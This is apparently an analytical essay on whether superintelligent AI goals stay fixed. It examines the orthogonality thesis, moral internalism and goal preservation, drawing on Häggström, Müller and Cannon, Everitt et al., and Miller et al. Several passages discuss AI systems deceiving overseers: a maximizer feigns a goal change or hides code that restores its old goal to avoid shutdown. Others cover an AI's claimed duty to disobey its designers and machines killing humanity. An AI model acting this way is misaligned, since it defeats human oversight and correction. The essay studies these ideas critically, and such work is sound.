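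Armstrong mentions an argument, based on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's book *Reason and Morality*, that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Roughly, Gewirth reasons that an agent needs freedom and well-being in order to act, so it must claim a right to them, and to be consistent it must grant the same right to all other agents. The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is weak. A paperclip maximizer needs to stay in operation, but it can defend itself without believing that anyone has a duty to leave it alone. If it claims no right for itself, it can ignore the rights of others without being inconsistent.

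### Learning about morality and caring about it

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Railton (2020) suggests that the ability to respond to evidence and the ability to respond to ethical considerations may develop from a common root. If they do, removing a highly intelligent system's ethical sensitivity would seriously damage its ability to solve problems.

Railton draws partly on research about children. To predict the people around them, infants have to learn that others have goals and beliefs different from their own. They also watch how people interact to decide whom to imitate and learn from. By age three or four, children question adults' rules that they think are harmful or unfair. Railton also cites evidence that psychopaths tend to have difficulty with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves.

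He acknowledges that some ruthless people are intelligent and do well by taking advantage of others. But he argues that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is easier than building one. For instance, self-driving cars that shared their data would learn to drive safely in more situations than cars that used it to compete with each other.

The evidence about psychopaths concerns human brains, and a machine might not have the same link between moral indifference and poor attention. The car example shows that cooperation is useful, but a paperclip maximizer could cooperate for that reason alone. If it made copies of itself with the same goal, they could pool their data without caring about one another. As Dung notes, Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. His argument therefore bears mainly on which systems people can build and which they are likely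 to build.

Dung replies that being able to reason about morality is different from having moral goals. A superintelligence might answer the question of what it ought to do better than anyone else, and write better ethics papers, without wanting to do what it ought to do. This is a good reply to anyone who expects knowledge alone to change the machine's goal. It is less effective against Railton, because a system with ethical sensitivity in his sense also gives weight to other agents' goals for their own sake when it makes decisions.

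If Railton's hypothesis is right, a machine might not learn to understand others thoroughly without coming to care about them to some extent. But he describes modelling other agents and giving weight to their goals as separate abilities, and people can use the first without the second, as a poker player does when working out what an opponent is thinking in order to take their money.

### The amoralist

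Dung then accepts, for the sake of argument, a strong form of moral internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something necessarily has a reason or some motivation to do it. Many internalists accept this only for people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither, so their view would not guarantee that its moral judgements would affect its behaviour.

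The usual challenge to strong internalism is the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as a seemingly rational, strong-willed person who appears to make moral judgements but is completely indifferent to them. There may be real cases. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions patients with brain damage like that of Phineas Gage, whose behaviour changed after an iron rod went through his head in 1848. Some philosophers think such patients can still judge what is right but are no longer motivated to do it.

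Strong internalists usually accept that people can talk and behave this way, but deny that these people make sincere moral judgements. According to the philosopher R. M. Hare, an amoralist who calls something wrong may be using the word in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Others think the amoralist does not properly understand moral words. Dung applies this to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but Dung finds this "not comforting" because the view does not rule out such a machine.

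A critic may answer that a superintelligence would not lack such an important kind of understanding, and that moral truth may motivate every mind that grasps it, even one that begins with no interest in morality. The Arbital article calls this view "universalist moral internalism" and accepts that it contradicts the orthogonality thesis. It also says that most modern internalists hold a more modest view, that a speaker who calls an act right is partly claiming to be motivated by it. This view is about what the speaker's words mean, and does not imply that the act would motivate every other mind.

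We can test Dung's reply against the universalist view by imagining a machine that predicts exactly what people will say about any moral question, however long they reflect on it. The machine can also state the correct answer, yet it keeps making paperclips. The critic might say that it hasn't truly grasped morality, because then it would have stopped. But this makes motivation part of what "grasp" means, and Dung's reply still works because the machine can exist and act without grasping morality in that sense.

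The critic could instead say that no machine with these abilities could remain indifferent. This contradicts the thesis, and calling the machine an amoralist does not answer it. But the critic must explain how a correct answer about morality would change the choices of a machine that ranks its plans only by how many paperclips it predicts they will produce. If such a machine is impossible, something must prevent builders from combining that ranking with those predictions, and the universalist view does not identify it.

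Sekatskaya defends natural moral agreement but does not treat moral knowledge as irresistible. On this view, free agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, which is why we can praise or blame them. Sekatskaya still expects an AI that is a genuine moral agent to follow the true morality. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an AI that is free to do wrong could know that it should stop making paperclips, continue anyway, and deserve the blame.

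### If the objection succeeds

Even if all four premises are true, humanity might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour our survival. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which hedonistic utilitarianism is correct, so the right thing to do is whatever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to convert as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement, so it would kill us all, as a paperclip maximizer would.

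If this morality were true but a superintelligence could know it without being compelled to follow it, the designers would have to decide whether to make following it the machine's goal. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe becomes hedonium, but a small part, perhaps the Milky Way, is left for humans and other animals. About a hundred billion galaxies could still be used to produce pleasure, and civilisations in our own galaxy could last for billions of years.

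The true morality could also cause conflict without requiring anyone's death. Sekatskaya argues that if an AI discovered that its designers had given it the wrong values, it would have a duty to disobey the designers. They would be likely to disagree about the AI itself, which might conclude that it is a moral agent while its designers insist that it is only a tool. The designers might be unable to tell whether it had found a moral truth or made a mistake, since they do not agree among themselves about the true morality.

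## Would a paperclip maximizer revise its own goal?

A machine might give up paperclips just by thinking about what it was doing, without discovering any moral truth. A person who has spent twenty years on a political cause may decide it was not worth the effort and take up something else. A superintelligence would be better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, so it seems odd to suppose it could not do the same.

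### The Go player and the promise

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means general intelligence (the wide-ranging human kind taken further) in the first and instrumental intelligence in the second. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

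Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not seem to help. Suppose it means instrumental intelligence in both premises. Chess programs have plenty of that and threaten nobody, because they model nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to model things outside the game, such as its power supply and other ways to weaken an opponent. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to step back and ask what is relevant as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But a machine that can step back as the general does could presumably also consider whether the war is worth winning.

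Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. According to people who worry about such machines, it could work out that it would win if it robbed a bank and bribed its opponent, but it could not conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction between what it could and could not work out arbitrary.

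A program that ranks plans by its chance of winning has a reason to consider anything that affects that chance, and promises might affect it a good deal. The program could also consider whether keeping promises is good in itself, but the answer would not change how it ranks the plans.

Häggström similarly distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely than a less intelligent agent to believe it. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping a promise is better, all else equal, is false, and a superintelligent Go player would reject it for that reason. A critic can fairly reply that "better" does not mean that, but the objection then depends once more on whether moral truths motivate by themselves.

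Müller and Cannon see four ways to defend the paperclip maximizer. Perhaps it cannot reflect on its goals, can but does not, reflects on them but never revises them, or revises them but does not act on the new ones. They reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström also rejects the first and the last. A superintelligence must, by definition, be able to reflect on goals at least as well as people can. Since a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve, a machine that had revised its goal would act on the new one. He leaves open how often a superintelligence would think about its final goal, which may depend on its design. He argues that it could think about the goal as often as it liked and still rarely change it, because it would judge every alternative by the goal it already had.

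The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer could not rise above its narrow view and see that, for example, preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, an answer he later admitted was slightly circular. The answer fails if moral truth motivates every sufficiently intelligent mind.

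Humans revise their goals, but one species cannot show that every intelligent mind must do so. The human example therefore does not refute the claim that a paperclip maximizer is possible. It is better evidence about how an AI with a humanlike mind would tend to behave.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

Yudkowsky uses an example about Gandhi to explain why an agent would keep its goal. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want anyone killed and foresees that he would kill people if he took it. It makes no difference to him that he would be content with his new desires afterwards. In the same way, an agent keeps its present final goal because changing it would make that goal less likely to be achieved. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity.

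Suppose, for example, that a machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day and has enough steel for ten days. At the end of the first day, it can keep its goal or switch to making thumbtacks at the same rate. Switching would leave it with 1,000 paperclips instead of 10,000, which is a much worse result by its present goal.

An agent could instead score the plans by whichever goal it will hold at each moment. Switching then earns 1,000 points for the first day's paperclips and 9,000 for the thumbtacks, so the two plans tie. An agent that scores plans this way should look for an easier goal. If it could adopt one that awarded a million points a day for doing nothing, it would expect 9,001,000 points from switching and would give up paperclips.

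Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed such choices mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), which distinguishes three kinds of agent. A realistic agent scores the future with its present utility function and foresees how a new one would change its behaviour. An ignorant agent also uses its present utility function but does not foresee the change. A hedonistic agent scores each part of the future with the utility function it will have then. In the example, they would score the plans as follows.

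| Agent | Keep making paperclips | Switch to thumbtacks | Switch to the effortless goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ignorant | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hedonistic | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,001,000 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that hedonistic agents will change their utility functions, that ignorant agents may do so, and that realistic agents will make only changes that are harmless by their current utility functions. Whether an agent keeps its goal therefore depends on how it evaluates possible futures, not only on its intelligence.

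A paperclip maximizer would judge a change to its goal by how many paperclips would result, because its utility function counts paperclips and not the machine's future satisfaction. The same distinction applies to a machine that finds the internal counter of its progress and sets it to an enormous number. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, say that we would have been mistaken about such a machine's goal, which was to raise the number on the counter. That description is reasonable, but it also means that engineers could easily believe they had built a paperclip maximizer when they had built something else.

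### Could learning about the world change the goal?

The philosopher Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, objects that this reasoning treats what an agent wants as separate from what it believes. An agent has to understand its goal in terms of its picture of the world, and that picture changes as it learns. He borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether a piece of bent wire is still a paperclip if making paperclips has used up all the paper and all the people who might use them. A superintelligence might decide that it is not, and so stop well before turning the universe into paperclips.

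The designers could try to avoid the puzzle by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes without saying what the objects are for. Totschnig answers that even technical terms depend on scientific theories. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. If those theories turned out to be confused, the machine would have to reinterpret its instructions, just as we would if someone told us to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from things as they burned.

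A discovery could undermine any definition, but some definitions survive even major discoveries. Relativity changed how physicists understood length and time without changing which objects count as paperclips. Totschnig also grants that his opponents can say the goal stays nominally the same while the machine's understanding of it improves. A machine that decided a paperclip must have paper to hold might build paper mills as well as wire factories, and its goal would still look pointless to us.

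Totschnig's other argument is about whether the machine would accept the goal at all. He thinks a general intelligence would understand what goals are, including that a goal gets its authority from some value it is supposed to serve. It would therefore ask what making paperclips is good for, and adopt the goal only if it found an answer. He expects the original goal to change regardless of whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

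It is unclear why discovering that nothing justifies making paperclips would stop the machine. If it already had a higher value that its goals had to serve, making paperclips was never its final goal. If it had no such value, it would treat the discovery as one more fact about the world and still choose the plan that produced the most paperclips. For the argument to work, the discovery must motivate the machine by itself, and Totschnig does not explain how it would.

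The computer scientist Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, also finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence with such a rigid idea of a paperclip, but points out that this does not show none could exist. Dennis still doubts that goals would stay fixed. No machine can have a perfect model of reality, so one that would never knowingly change its utility function might change it by mistake. A machine with little time might also choose the first plan that looked good enough, and that plan could include a change of goal.

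Totschnig starts by claiming that a general AI "may very well" modify its final goal, and ends by calling the fear of a paperclip AI unfounded. His conclusion would refute the possibility claim, but his arguments support only his opening claim. Together with Dennis's points, those arguments are a good reason not to predict confidently that a machine's goal will stay fixed. Totschnig accepts that this is both good and bad news, because a machine built to serve humanity might not keep its goal either.

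### When switching makes more paperclips

Goal preservation has exceptions, because an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its goal only when keeping it would help to achieve that goal. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer captured by a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximizer's source code. The captor orders the maximizer to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Obeying would lead to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal.

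Whether a paperclip maximizer should obey depends partly on which theory of rational choice is correct. Häggström notes that it would obey under the two classical theories but apparently not under functional decision theory, which is newer and more controversial. One motivation for that theory is the idea that an agent might protect itself from blackmail by being the kind that does not give in.

Miller and colleagues describe a case without a captor, in which a paperclip maximizer is about as intelligent as a human and its programmers can still turn it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they know it would have no reason to keep the promise once they could no longer turn it off. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check. The change makes sense by its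 old standard, since a machine that has been turned off makes no paperclips. Because of its new utility function, it no longer wants to kill everyone when it later becomes powerful enough to do so.

Such a change makes sense only if the agent expects to do better by its old goal, cares how others will treat it, and can let them see at least part of its utility function. The proof by Everitt and colleagues does not cover these cases, because it assumes that a new goal affects the world only through what the agent then does. Here, other agents react to the goal itself. But the machine would do even better by its old goal if it kept that goal and fooled the programmers into believing it had changed. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might also change sincerely while hiding a program in its code that would later restore the old goal. The bargain is harder to reach because the programmers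 have to worry about such tricks.

A series of sensible changes can also end badly. In another example, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a third AI, whose goal is to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, and which threatens war unless they adopt that goal. They give in, because peace would allow so many more thumbtacks that their shared goal favors it even if every paperclip is lost. The former paperclip maximizer ends up with the goal of ridding the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by adding a rule against any further change that was worse by its original goal, but its ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

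Miller and colleagues present such cases as counterexamples to what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in any given environment. They do not dispute what they call the weak thesis, the claim that more or less any such combination can exist in some environment. Their strong and weak theses differ over the agent's environment, so the strong thesis is not the same as Arbital's "strong form", the no-extra-difficulty claim. Miller and colleagues also say that the full thesis holds for an AI so powerful that it need not care how others treat it.

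The possibility claim therefore still holds. The machine in each example first gives up its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips, so anyone who relies on these examples has to accept that an intelligent paperclip maximizer can exist, at least for a while. But the examples do undermine the prediction that goals stay fixed. A more intelligent machine will probably understand bargaining better and see more opportunities to gain by changing its goal, so what it pursues may come to depend on its intelligence.

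### Is dropping a goal ever a mistake?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge goal preservation more directly in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*). They argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take a means that its goals require. In the ten-day example, the machine wants paperclips on the first day and makes them. From the second day it makes none, but it no longer wants any, so it seems never to neglect a goal while it has that goal.

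The argument relies on a distinction between choosing suitable means to an end and having good reasons for the end. Bostrom and others who expect machines to preserve their goals appeal only to rationality in choosing means, since they allow that a machine's final goal may be absurd. Some philosophers hold that this kind of rationality requires only that an agent's attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that, on this "wide-scope" view, someone who intends an end but not the necessary means can resolve the conflict by intending the means or by dropping the end. They can also stop believing that the means is necessary, although that seems less rational.

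The obvious reply is that the machine makes its mistake on the first evening, when it decides to switch goals. It still wants paperclips then, and it can predict that switching will mean 9,000 fewer of them. Melting down its only wire-bending machine that evening would also be a mistake at the time, even though production would not fall until the morning. The next day's production depends just as much on keeping the goal.

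Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and treat the goal as a special case. They argue that an agent that destroys its tools will later have a goal it cannot achieve, while an agent that drops its goal will never fail at a goal it has at the time. But destroying the tools is irrational because the agent gives up, without compensation, something it knows it needs for what it now wants, not because it will fail later.

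The answer depends largely on what it means to have a goal. Someone might want to finish a crossword only while they feel like it, and by their own standards they lose nothing if they stop. The paperclip maximizer's goal has no such condition. Its utility function counts the paperclips that will exist on the tenth day, whatever the machine wants by then, so the plan to switch goals scores 1,000 when the machine decides.

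The timing argument does not undermine the possibility claim, because an agent that is rationally free to drop its goal is also free to keep it. The argument also does not imply that machines will drop their goals. If it is correct, instrumental rationality alone does not require an agent to keep its goal, so anyone who predicts that the goal will stay fixed needs another reason, such as how engineers build the machine. Rational agents might still tend to keep their goals. In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow uses decision theory to examine what agents with randomly selected desires would do, and finds a bias in favour of preserving those desires.

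### Where changing goals might settle

Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures a superintelligence's goal as a point moving through the space of all possible goals, and asks where it could come to rest. If the orthogonality thesis is right, most points are possible resting places, and a machine that starts out maximizing paperclips can keep that goal. If there is a true morality that every superintelligence discovers and obeys, there is only one resting place, or a few if that morality sometimes allows a free choice between equally good actions. The goal might also keep changing forever.

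Between these extremes, competition might produce a limited number of stable end points that have nothing to do with morality. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs with the same technology fighting over scarce resources, where any AI that falls slightly behind is destroyed. Let p be the share of an AI's utility function devoted to influencing other AIs, for example by being a trustworthy ally, and let 1 − p be the share left for its original goals. If a higher p brings in more resources, and the AIs cannot agree to limit it, p will rise towards 1 in all the survivors. A machine that began with paperclips as its only goal would end up giving them very little weight.

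The survivors might then have nearly the same utility function, or they might settle into a mixture of different kinds. For example, if an aggressive AI does best against passive ones but two aggressive AIs ruin each other, some of each kind will survive. Either way, the surviving goals would be much less varied than the goals the machines started with. But this narrowing depends on fierce competition and a failure to cooperate, and a single AI far ahead of all the others would face neither.

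If goals could settle at several end points, designers would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but more than if every machine ended up with the same goal. Häggström says their main task would be to find out which end points are good for people and give the machine a starting goal that would move towards one of them.
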